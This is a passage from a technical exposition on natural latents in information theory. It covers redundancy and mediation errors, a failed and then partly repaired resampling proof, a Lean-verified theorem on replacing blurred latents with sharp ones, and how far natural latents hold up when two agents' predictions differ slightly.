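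Suppose the temperature of a room varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3°C. Alice's and Bob's thermometers make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. The correlation ρ between their readings is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

The Gács–Körner information is zero, as it is for any Gaussian pair without perfect correlation. The mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or 1.20 bits. Wyner's information is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), or 2.12 bits, and the true temperature is a latent that attains it. By the sum rule, the total redundancy error is the difference between the two, log₂(1 + ρ). If the latent explains the whole correlation, each observer therefore misses

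½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits,

or 0.46 bits for these thermometers.

We can check this directly. After one reading, Alice's estimate of the temperature has a standard deviation of 0.95°C. Bob's reading would reduce this to 0.69°C, which divides the variance by 1.9. For a normal distribution, dividing the variance by k provides ½ log₂ k bits of information, so Bob's reading would provide ½ log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.46 bits.

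As the thermometers improve and ρ approaches 1, each observer's error rises towards half a bit, because a second, equally accurate reading still roughly halves the variance left by the first. The error falls to zero only at ρ = 1, when the two readings are identical and either can serve as the latent.

| Error of each thermometer | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Each redundancy error with exact mediation (bits) | Lowest possible value of the largest error (bits) | Uncertainty after one reading | After both |
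|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 2.1°C | 1.7°C |
| 1°C | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.183 | 0.95°C | 0.69°C |
| 0.3°C | 0.990 | 2.83 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 0.30°C | 0.21°C |
| 0.1°C | 0.999 | 4.41 | 0.4996 | 0.207 | 0.10°C | 0.07°C |

### The trade-off and its floor

The observers can do better by letting the latent leave some correlation unexplained. Suppose the readings still have a correlation of r once the latent is known. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1 − r²), and the best latent gives each observer a redundancy error of

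½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

For a given mediation error, no latent can reduce both redundancy errors below this level. By the sum rule, minimising their total means finding the least informative latent with that mediation error, a problem that Sula and Gastpar solved for Gaussian variables. For ρ = 0.9, the curve includes these points:

| Mediation error (bits) | Each observer's redundancy error (bits) |
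|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

The curve is steepest at the start, where leaving 0.01 bits of correlation unexplained saves each observer 0.08 bits. At the other end, the latent is a constant, so every observer knows it, but it explains none of the correlation.

The largest of the three errors is smallest when all three are equal, which happens at r = ρ/(1 + ρ). This minimum approaches 0.2075 bits as ρ approaches 1. For ρ = 0.9, it is 0.183 bits, so no latent satisfies all the conditions to within 0.1 bits.

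The latent that reaches this floor behaves exactly like the reading of a third thermometer that is as accurate as the other two. The three readings are interchangeable, so the information that two of them share once the third is known is the same for every pair. A perfect record of the temperature would explain more of the correlation but would be harder to infer from a single thermometer. The third reading is imprecise enough to balance the correlation left unexplained against the difficulty of inferring the latent.

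A floor of a fifth of a bit matters much more when the readings are weakly correlated, because the floor is fixed while the information they share grows with their correlation. The floor is 41 per cent of that information at ρ = 0.5 and under 5 per cent at ρ = 0.999.

Observers usually share more than one feature of a scene. Suppose they share three independent features, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. According to *Gaussian Natural Latents*, the best latent reduces every strong correlation to a common level, the "waterline", and omits features whose correlation is below it. With a mediation error under 0.20 bits, the latent includes all three features. Between 0.20 and 0.71 bits it includes only the first two, and above 0.71 bits it includes only the first.

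*Gaussian Natural Latents* predicts from this that shared concepts lose features one at a time as observers move apart, instead of blurring. In the formulas, however, the information about each feature shrinks gradually to zero, and only the number of features changes in jumps. When the waterline is 0.29, for example, the latent contains only 0.016 bits about the third feature.

### Outside the Gaussian case

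The formulas and the floor of a fifth of a bit depend on the variables being Gaussian, but the sum rule doesn't. *Gaussian Natural Latents* describes Gaussian variables as a toy case and says it is unclear how much they reveal about other distributions.

The half-bit error does appear elsewhere, for example when two people each roll the same biased die many times. The die's bias explains all of the correlation between their results. Doubling the number of rolls halves the variance of an estimate of one face's probability, so somebody interested in a single face always gains about half a bit from the other person's rolls. Carol's coin gives the same result, if its bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

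| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share (bits) | What the second batch adds about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.499 |

A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, so the last column would approach 2.5 bits for its full bias. Both examples involve a quantity that can take any value in a range. More data let each observer distinguish finer differences, but some even finer ones are always visible only in the combined data.

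Discrete variables behave differently from Gaussian ones, for which the redundancy error rises towards half a bit as the noise disappears. For the noisy copy of a bit, the error falls to zero. The best exact mediator gives each observer an error of 0.171 bits if the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 0.020 bits if an independent bit replaces the copy only 1 per cent of the time.

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that such a sudden drop is impossible for variables with a fixed, finite number of values. If the joint distribution of the observations changes by ε in total variation, the smallest achievable errors can rise by at most 2h(ε) + ε log₂ m. Here h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, and m is the number of possible values of whichever variable has more. Replacing a perfect copy 1 per cent of the time changes the distribution by 0.005, so some latent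 has all three errors below 0.1 bits. The limit grows with m and does not apply to continuous variables, which have infinitely many values.

A change of units can therefore remove most of the half-bit error. Suppose the thermometers have errors of only 0.01°C but display whole degrees. The displays then disagree about 1 per cent of the time. If the latent is Alice's display, the mediation error and Alice's redundancy error are both zero, and Bob's redundancy error is at most about 0.1 bits. With unrounded readings, the latent that explains the whole correlation would give Alice and Bob a redundancy error of half a bit each.

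### Do two observers ever hold the same concept?

Two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept when the variables are Gaussian, or when every combination of observations is possible. In these cases, no informative variable is certain to come out the same for both observers.

But half a bit is a relative measure. With thermometers that err by 0.1°C, it is the difference between knowing the temperature to within about 0.1°C and about 0.07°C. With thermometers that err by 0.01°C, the difference is still half a bit but only a few thousandths of a degree. Someone setting a heater would not notice it, and a decision whose loss changes smoothly with temperature would incur almost no extra loss.

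A decision with a sharp threshold can still depend on the half bit. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for guessing the temperature to within the typical error of a single thermometer, however small that error is. When the thermometers are accurate, the agent succeeds about 68 per cent of the time with one reading and about 84 per cent with two. Better thermometers don't close this gap, because the guess must then be more precise too. The half bit therefore matters only to someone who needs all the precision the data allow.

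Concepts with a few distinct values can be much closer to identical. Suppose Alice and Bob each take several readings of the same fair bit, and each reading is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. Their results are correlated only through the bit. After one reading, each observer has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. After five readings, 0.043 bits remain, and after eleven, 0.0015. More readings can bring the uncertainty as close to zero as desired, but never exactly to zero.

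Communication can give two observers exactly the same concept. If Alice announces her reading and Bob hears it correctly, that number becomes part of what both observe, and both can repeat it with certainty. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved more generally that exchanging messages in this way can only lower the tension between two people's views. The floor applies to observers who must find a shared concept from separate data.

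## Can a blurred shared concept be replaced by a sharp one?

The translation theorem needs a sharp concept, one whose value each observation nearly determines, but many shared concepts are blurred. In an example from a discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror may learn little more about the temperature from the person's skin, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature. A sharp replacement might be whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror, but this works only if goose pimples start or stop at nearly the same temperature.

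The blurred kind is a stochastic natural latent and the sharp kind is a deterministic one. They share the mediation condition. For redundancy, the stochastic kind uses the weak errors from the previous section, such as I(Λ;X₂|X₁), and the deterministic kind uses the strict ones, such as H(Λ|X₁). The gap between the two is

H(Λ|X₁) − I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = H(Λ|X₁,X₂),

which is the uncertainty that remains after both observations. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, but the reverse can fail badly. In the example of Carol's coin, a second batch of 1,000 flips adds only half a bit about the bias to what the first batch revealed. But no number of flips reveals all of the bias's decimal places, so H(Λ|X₁) is infinite.

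### What a blurred concept guarantees

In March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a version of their theory for stochastic natural latents. It guarantees only that Alice's latent is a "stochastic function" of Bob's. This means Bob can feed his latent into a channel and get a variable that relates to the observations exactly as Alice's does. If Alice's latent is a temperature plus an unrelated coin flip, Bob can add his own coin flip, but it will match hers only half the time.

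The guarantee also requires Alice's and Bob's latents to be independent given the observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, Alice's latent is a private coin flip, and Bob's latent shows whether that coin matches X₁. Neither latent alone carries any information about the observations, so both are exact stochastic natural latents. Yet together they determine X₁, so Bob's latent doesn't contain everything relevant in Alice's. Alice can prevent this by using fresh randomness to redraw her latent from its distribution given the observations. Bob can then translate this statistical copy of her concept rather than her original latent.

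Deterministic latents avoid both problems, because a function of the observations has no randomness left once the observations are known. Theorems about them also have shorter proofs and better bounds, according to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell had kept stochastic latents because they are more general, though they later called the extra condition on them an "ugly and confusing caveat". If many systems had good stochastic latents but no good deterministic ones, the deterministic theory would apply to far fewer systems. In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof that a good stochastic latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one.

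### The exact case

The proof is short if all the errors are zero. When a line joins two dots in the previous section's diagram, zero redundancy error means that those two observations give the latent the same probability distribution. That distribution is therefore the same throughout each connected group of dots, so the latent contains no information about the observations except which group they belong to.

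The block label, the name of the group, is the deterministic latent we want. Each observation determines it, and it also mediates between the observations, meaning that they are independent given the label. The observations are independent given the original latent, and they stay independent when we also condition on the label, because the label is a function of X₁. Once we know the label, the original latent provides no further information about the observations, so we can drop it.

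This argument collapses if every combination of values has some probability, because the block label is then a constant.

### A proof with a factor of nine

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof for the approximate case in August 2025. It started by resampling the latent, replacing Λ with a new variable Λ′ drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Because the draw uses only X₂, I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) is exactly zero. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), they argued that the other redundancy error stays small. If both original errors are at most ε, then I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) was supposed to be at most 9ε.

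The argument had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a blank most of the time, at random. If it survives with probability p, every error shrinks by the factor p. Any violation of the bound would therefore also occur with arbitrarily small errors, so it seems enough to check those.
2. When two distributions P and Q are very close, their KL divergence is about 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance between their square roots (the Hellinger distance).
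3. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. Three hops, each at most √(ε/2) long on average, connect the resampled latent's distribution given X₂ to its distribution given X₁. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

The second half of the main proof improved the resampled latent until none of its three errors could fall without another rising. Any two of its values would then predict either the same distribution of X₂ or distributions that don't overlap. Merging the values with equal predictions would give a latent that X₂ determines exactly, much like the block label. This argument needed a starting latent with one redundancy error exactly zero and the other errors small, so the proof depended on resampling to produce one.

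### Why the proof failed

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (2026) describe a fatal flaw in their attempted proof. The approximation in the second step is accurate only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome. The first step shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, which reduces the difference between them but leaves their ratio unchanged.

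Two of the coins from an earlier section, which land heads with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, show the problem. Their KL divergence is 0.036 nats, but the approximation gives 0.016, which is too low by a factor of 2.2. Making heads a thousand times rarer for both coins shrinks both figures a thousandfold, so the approximation is still too low by the same factor. With a more extreme ratio between the coins' probabilities of heads, the approximation can be hundreds of times too low.

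Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample to the resampling theorem had an error more than 10 times the original one, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the error had no upper limit relative to the original. These counterexamples were distributions that put almost all their probability on one outcome and gave some others probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical search had suggested a limit of about 8ε. It had also found similar exceptions, which they took for rounding errors.

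An example with two alarms shows how a small error can grow. Alice's alarm sounds on one occasion in a million. Bob's alarm sounds whenever hers does, and also sounds alone on another one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire when Alice's alarm sounds, and never a fire when it doesn't. The latent is whether there is a fire.

Alice learns nothing more about fires from Bob's alarm, so one redundancy error is zero. When Bob's alarm sounds, the chance of a fire is 1 in 2,000, and hearing from Alice would change that to either 1 in 1,000 or zero. The second redundancy error, averaged over all occasions, is about a billionth of a bit.

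We now resample the latent from Bob's alarm by declaring a fire 1 time in 2,000 when it sounds. Half of these fires happen while Alice's alarm is silent. When her alarm is silent, the chance of a declared fire is 1 in 2 billion, but it rises to 1 in 2,000 if Bob's alarm sounds. On average, Bob's alarm adds about ten billionths of a bit to what Alice knows about the latent, which is ten times the larger of the original errors. If the alarms sound once in a trillion occasions instead, the new error is 20 times the larger original one, and this ratio keeps growing as the alarms become rarer.

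In the original distribution, a fire never occurs while Alice's alarm is silent, so misjudging the probability of that combination adds little error. Resampling makes the combination possible, and the KL divergence is then large if it was treated as almost impossible. This example doesn't refute the broader conjecture, however, because the fire explains almost none of the correlation between the alarms. It is therefore a poor natural latent from the start, and a constant would have nearly the same total error.

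The failure also doesn't affect the translation theorem, because its proof doesn't use resampling. But Wentworth and Lorell can no longer be sure that restricting attention to deterministic latents loses no generality.

### The part that survives

A weaker result about combining the two redundancy conditions does hold. Suppose Bob states the probabilities of the latent given X₂. Alice, who sees only X₁, averages over the statements that Bob might make:

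R(Λ|X₁) = Σ P(x₂|X₁) P(Λ|x₂), summed over the values x₂.

If D is the average KL divergence of the true distribution P(Λ|X₁,X₂) from Alice's forecast R, then

D ≤ I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

To prove this, we split D into two parts. The first is what Alice loses by not seeing X₂ even if she forecasts perfectly from X₁, which is I(Λ;X₂|X₁). The second is the divergence of the best forecast, P(Λ|X₁), from R(Λ|X₁). P(Λ|X₁) is P(Λ|X₁,X₂) averaged over the possible values of X₂, and R(Λ|X₁) is P(Λ|X₂) averaged with the same weights. Since KL divergence is convex, the second part is at most the average divergence of P(Λ|X₁,X₂) from P(Λ|X₂), which is I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

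For the alarms, D is about a billionth of a bit, within the bound. The failed theorem used the same forecast R but averaged the log-ratios over the resampled distribution, where a fire can occur while Alice is silent. The result that holds averages them over the true distribution, which rules this out. KL divergence doesn't chain in general, as an earlier section explained, and this result holds only because both parts of D are averages over the true distribution.

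Lorell also repaired the resampling step in October 2025 by measuring every error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each error of the resampled latent is then at most five times the sum of the original three errors. This divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so a rare event can't dominate it, even when the estimate of its probability is far too low. But the result doesn't bound the conditional entropies that the translation theorem uses, so it didn't settle the original conjecture.

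### Looking for the worst case

The two trivial latents from the previous section, a constant and a copy of one observation, are both deterministic. The constant has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has a total error of H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has a total error of H(X₂|X₁). A constant therefore works well for nearly independent observations, and a copy works well for nearly identical ones.

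Gillen and Harwood searched for distributions where a stochastic latent does much better than any deterministic one. For two binary observations, the worst ratio they found was about 1.82, which occurs for the noisy bit when the reading is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. If the bit and its reading agree, the best stochastic latent takes their common value 95 per cent of the time. If they disagree, it takes 0 or 1 with equal probability.

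| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Total with weak redundancy errors (bits) | Total with strict redundancy errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latent | 0.070 | 0.275 | 1.005 |
| Copy of the bit | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Constant | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The random latent is almost twice as good as the others by the weak standard but about twice as bad by the strict one. No function of the two bits beats the copy or the constant by the strict standard. The four combinations of bit and reading form a loop in which neighbours differ in only one of the two. A non-constant function must change value at least twice around this loop, and each change adds at least a quarter of a bit of error.

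For observations with three values each, the largest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79. Gillen and Harwood took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They also nearly had a proof for two fair bits, with the same limit of 1.82.

They hoped to prove the general case by showing that the constant or one of the two copies always has an error at most a fixed multiple of any stochastic latent's error. A comment on their post gives a counterexample. Suppose two strings of 2,000 random bits have the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of 1,000 bits. A general proof therefore needs a way to find partial functions of the observations, such as "the first half of the string".

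### The theorem of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof for any two observations with finitely many possible values. Some function Γ of the observations satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

for every latent Λ, where C is the same number for all distributions. The left side is the total error of a deterministic latent, and the bracket is the total error of a stochastic one. A single Γ works for every Λ, which makes the theorem stronger than the original conjecture in that respect.

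Lorell spent about a month using language models to develop the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The formal statement in such a proof may still differ from the intended one, but another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and the proof also works for that version with a little extra code.

The first proved value of C was 1,771. Later Lean proofs reduced it to 698 and then to 96. Lorell expected the best possible value to be about 1.84, close to what the numerical searches had found, but a later lower bound shows that C must be at least 1.948. The searches had again missed the worst case, though by much less than in 2025.

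Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number. It covers latents that each observation determines by itself, latents that the remaining observations still determine when any one is dropped, and the cases in between.

The proof shows that a sharp latent exists but gives no practical way to find it. For two observations with ten possible values each, a computer could in principle compare every function of the pair, but the 100 combinations of values can be divided into groups in more than 10¹¹⁵ ways. Lorell has not published a version of the proof in ordinary prose and hopes for a simpler, constructive one.

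### The errors can change places

The theorem limits only the total error, so the sharp latent may have a much larger mediation error than the blurred one. A more useful theorem would keep the mediation error at or below its original level and let only the redundancy errors grow, but that version is false whatever constant is used.

In one example, the two variables are a fair bit and a reading of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The latent equals the bit with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank, as decided by a separate, biased coin. A blank latent leaves the correlation between the bit and the reading unchanged, so the mediation error is 99 per cent of their mutual information, or 0.526 bits. The only nonzero redundancy error is 1 per cent of the bit's entropy given the reading (0.469 bits), or 0.0047 bits.

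A sharp replacement can't be constant, because a constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly above the limit. By the same loop argument as before, any other function of the two bits has total redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the original. If the coin shows the bit one time in a million, the ratio is a million.

Switching at random between two sharp latents gives a blurred latent whose errors can be any weighted average of theirs, depending on the probabilities used. A sharp latent can't include this random choice, so it has to be one of the two.

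However, the counterexample is fragile. If the sharp latent is allowed 0.01 bits more mediation error than the blurred one, a constant qualifies as the sharp latent whenever the coin shows the bit less than about 1.9 per cent of the time, so the ratio in this family of examples never exceeds 53. If the mediation error is allowed to double, the ratio never exceeds 2. The example also does not contradict Lorell's version, which adds the errors, because the blurred latent and the constant have almost equal total errors.

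### What a factor of 96 costs

Suppose Alice's blurred latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, and Bob's latent mediates perfectly. Lorell's theorem gives Alice a sharp latent, and the translation theorem then limits Bob's uncertainty about it. Bob's chance of guessing it wrong is at most half his uncertainty in bits.

| Constant C | Bob's uncertainty about the sharp latent (bits) | Chance of a wrong guess |
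|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | at most 1.77 | at most 89% |
| 698 | at most 0.70 | at most 35% |
| 96 | at most 0.096 | at most 4.8% |
| 1.948, if a proof reaches it | at most 0.0019 | at most 0.1% |

Reducing the factor from 1,771 to 96 turned a useless guarantee into a fairly good one, but only for an unusually good blurred latent. If the total error is 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 still allows 0.96 bits of uncertainty, nearly the full 1 bit that a yes-or-no concept can contain.

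The sharp latent could also be a constant, which translates only trivially. A constant satisfies the theorem whenever the observations share at most C times as much information as the blurred latent's total error. If they share more, the sharp latent must contain at least the excess, because it has to explain that much of their correlation.

Carol's coin fails this test by a wide margin. The two batches of 1,000 flips share 3.88 bits, and the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem allows the sharp latent to be a constant. Shared information grows by only about 1.7 bits each time the batches become ten times larger, so the theorem would rule out a constant only once each batch had roughly 10⁵⁸ flips. If C were 1.948, batches of 1,000 would guarantee a sharp latent with at least 1.9 bits. The same difficulty affects precise measurements of continuous quantities, where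 a blurred latent must have an error of about a fifth of a bit (see the previous section).

A good sharp latent may still exist. For example, the side that came up more often in Carol's first batch is a sharp concept that translates well, and Alice can check this directly. For a particular system, measuring a candidate concept's strict errors will usually give a far better guarantee than measuring its weak errors and multiplying by 96.

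### Is there a largest redundant concept?

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked a harder question, whether any two observations have a largest redundant latent, one that contains nearly everything any other redundant latent reveals about the observations. Its errors could be at most a small constant times the error ε allowed for the others. In the exact case, the block label is such a latent. A positive answer would also have settled the question about sharp and blurred latents.

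The answer is no. As in an earlier example, let X₁ be a string of n random bits, and let X₂ be a copy that is completely erased with probability ε. Each bit of the string is then redundant to within ε bits. The whole string contains all of these bits, but its redundancy error is nε bits. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that error is 1 bit, a thousand times the error allowed for each bit.

Bob's version of the string, including the erasures, has a smaller error. Its only error is Alice's uncertainty about whether an erasure happened, which is 0.0114 bits, or 11 times ε. But this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. No compromise between the two latents avoids both problems, so a small enough ε and a long enough string push the ratio above any fixed constant.

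A weaker bound that depends on ε in some other way fails too. Suppose Alice has n independent random bits and Bob has a copy of each that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Each of Alice's bits is redundant to within 0.081 bits, so a largest redundant latent would need to reveal most of every bit. But any latent that carries information about a noisy pair has some redundancy error, because the pair's Gács–Körner common information is zero. The pairs are independent, so these errors add, and the total grows in proportion to n while ε stays the same.

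One proposed repair is to allow a latent more error if it contains more shared information. Alice's full string of 1,000 bits has an error of 81 bits, which is 8 per cent of its entropy, the same share as for one bit. Nobody has yet turned this into a general theorem. Such a theorem is unnecessary where a good deterministic natural latent exists, because that latent already determines every other latent that each observation nearly determines.

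## What if two minds' predictions only nearly agree?

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the two observations exactly the same joint distribution. In Wentworth and Lorell's words, the agents "have converged on the predictive distribution". They may disagree about everything else, and their shared predictions don't have to be accurate. But a person and an AI system that learned from different data will never agree on every probability. Small errors in mediation and redundancy make translation only slightly worse, but a counterexample Wentworth published in June 2024 shows that the same doesn't hold for small disagreements between the agents' predictions.

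### A million-bit channel

A string of a million random bits, X₁, enters a channel, and a string of a million bits, X₂, comes out. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and its output is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* first calculates how far apart these predictions are. In Alice's model, the strings almost always match. Alice gives each matching pair a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Bob gives it 2⁻⁵⁰ times that, so the log-ratio is 50 bits. In Bob's model, the strings almost always differ, and Alice gives each differing pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability Bob does. The KL divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions.

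Alice's natural latent is the input string, X₁. It mediates perfectly, and the output determines it except in the one case in 2⁵⁰ where the channel is broken. That case leaves a million bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 0.9 billionths of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty (a constant). It leaves unexplained only the correlation that would exist if the channel did copy, which also averages about 0.9 billionths of a bit.

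| Latent | Model | Mediation error (bits) | Larger redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's (the input string) | Alice's | 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| Alice's (the input string) | Bob's | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| Bob's (empty) | Bob's | 0.0000000009 | 0 |
| Bob's (empty) | Alice's | about 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each latent works very well in its owner's model, yet one contains a million bits and the other contains none. The translation theorem still holds, because it requires all three errors to be measured under the same distribution, and in either model one of those errors is about a million bits. But Alice and Bob can no longer get the theorem's guarantee by each checking only their own latent in their own model, which is what made the theorem attractive.

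The gap between the latents can be exponentially large compared with the divergence. If the strings have N bits and each agent assigns the other's view probability 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about N × 2⁻ᵏ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. With k = 20 and strings of 1,024 bits, the errors are about a thousandth of a bit. With k = 40, the strings can have over a million bits and the errors fall to about a millionth of a bit.

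If Bob ruled out copying altogether, Alice's predictions would diverge from his by about a million bits. Giving copying a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ reduces the divergence to 50 bits and adds less than a billionth of a bit to his latent's mediation error. This also explains why Wentworth and Lorell's factorization-transfer rule carries a diagram from one distribution to a nearby one only if the first satisfies it exactly. If the rule allowed even a billionth of a bit of error, it would limit the empty latent's mediation error in Alice's model to about 50 bits, but the actual error is a million bits.

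### Is 50 bits a small disagreement?

Fifty bits is as much evidence as a coin landing heads 50 times in a row, even though it is small next to a million. The total variation between Alice's and Bob's predictions is almost exactly 1, the maximum. A single use of the channel would settle their argument, because if the strings match, Bob's odds in favour of copying rise from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰. Alice and Bob can therefore disagree this much only about something neither has seen yet.

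*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers switching to another measure of closeness because the two distributions are intuitively very different. Total variation, the obvious candidate, also fails. Suppose Alice thinks the channel copies its input one time in 1,000, and Bob thinks it never does. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. The empty latent has a mediation error of zero in Bob's model but about 1,000 bits in Alice's, because one time in 1,000 the strings share a million bits.

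The size of the jump depends on the length of the strings.

| Length of each string (bits) | Total variation | Empty latent's mediation error in Alice's model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000007 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The disagreement is harmless for a concept with two possible values, but it causes problems for concepts that can contain a lot of information when some unlikely condition holds.

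Requiring a small KL divergence as well doesn't help. If Bob gives copying a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the divergence is below 0.02 bits in both directions and the total variation is still 0.001. Yet Bob's empty latent has a mediation error of 0.001 bits in his own model and 1,000 bits in Alice's. So the counterexample doesn't depend on the 50 bits, and two models can be close in both total variation and KL divergence while their concepts differ by 1,000 bits.

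### Wrong guesses and missing bits

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation is 0.001, Bob can plan as though the channel never copies, and his expected loss in Alice's model will differ from his own estimate by at most 0.001. The same total variation puts no fixed limit on an error measured in bits, because a rare case contributes in proportion to the amount of information involved.

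This suggests counting wrong guesses instead of bits, and a translation guarantee in those units does tolerate disagreement. Suppose that in Alice's model, each observation lets an observer guess her concept wrongly with probability at most a. Suppose Bob's latent mediates to within η in total variation in his own model, and that the two agents' predictions differ by at most d. Then Bob can use his latent to predict the guess that Alice would make from X₁, and in his model he is wrong with probability at most

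2a + η + d.

In Alice's model, the guess from X₁ and the guess from X₂ differ with probability at most 2a. Whether they differ depends only on the observations, so in Bob's model the probability is at most 2a + d. If Bob's latent mediated perfectly, this probability would change by at most η, and the two guesses would be independent given the latent. They then couldn't match more often than the guess from X₁ takes its most likely value given the latent. By naming that value, Bob is therefore right at least as often as the two guesses would match.

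If a, η and d are all 0.01, Bob is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time, however much information the concept contains. If Alice and Bob each give the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, d is almost 1 and the guarantee puts no useful limit on Bob's errors, as it should be. If they differ only over a one-in-1,000 chance that the channel copies, Bob can translate nearly all of the time and fails in the cases where it does copy.

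Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves similarly. By that measure, the empty latent's mediation error in Alice's model is 0.0005 bits instead of 1,000. However, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* defends KL divergence because the theory is meant to connect with information theory and thermodynamics. Wentworth and Lorell's proofs also rely on the way KL divergence adds up across parts of a model.

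### A concept that suits both agents

Alice and Bob could have chosen a better latent, the "matched string", which is X₁ if the two strings match and blank if they don't. Given the matched string, each observation provides almost no information about the other. Anyone who sees one string knows that the latent is either that string or blank, and in each model one of those possibilities has a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰. The total error is about 10⁻¹³ bits for both Alice and Bob, roughly a ten-thousandth of the error of their original latents.

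With this latent, the two agents share a concept and disagree only about how often it is blank. One reply to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* makes the related suggestion that people tend to keep two incompatible theories of a system separate and try to find out which is true, instead of averaging them into one set of concepts.

But Bob has hardly any reason to choose the matched string, because it improves on the empty latent by less than a billionth of a bit. If he gives copying no probability, the two are identical to him, and nothing in his model would lead him to form the concept.

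A stricter definition could remove the need to choose. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, considers a mixture of several distributions and a fixed rule for computing a latent from the observations. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of mixture weights, it is also natural to within ε for each distribution separately, because one can put all the weight on that distribution.

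The matched string passes this test well. In any mixture of Alice's and Bob's views, each of its redundancy errors is at most 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about whether the channel copies, while the empty latent's mediation error can reach a million bits. Two agents who insist on this kind of robustness can therefore check their latents in a common distribution, as the translation theorem requires. But they need a list of the possibilities to mix, and they get no protection against a possibility that neither has considered.

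The post also gives a weaker condition, which requires that the latent be natural to within ε at one set of weights and that small changes in the weights not change the error to first order. According to the post, the error under distribution j is then at most ε/αⱼ, where αⱼ is that distribution's weight.

This holds for redundancy even without the condition on small changes. The mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, so each separate error is at most ε/αⱼ. When a weight is tiny, the bound allows a large error. For example, Alice's input string has an error of 0.9 billionths of a bit under the mixture. Dividing by the weight 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits, which is its error if the channel is broken.

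For mediation, the result is false as stated. Let X₁ be a fair bit. In one distribution X₂ is a copy of X₁, and in the other it is the opposite. In an equal mixture of the two, the bits are independent, so the empty latent has no error. Their mutual information is at its minimum there, so small changes in the mixture weights have no first-order effect on it. The theorem would imply that the empty latent is exact in both distributions, but in each it leaves one bit of correlation unexplained. The proof wrongly treats the average of one distribution's log-ratio over another distribution as a KL divergence.

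For variables with finitely many values, the conclusion holds if the mediation error stays constant over a range of weights around the chosen ones. The error is then the same at every set of weights, including those that put all the weight on one distribution, so this assumption is close to the original strong condition.

### Resampled latents

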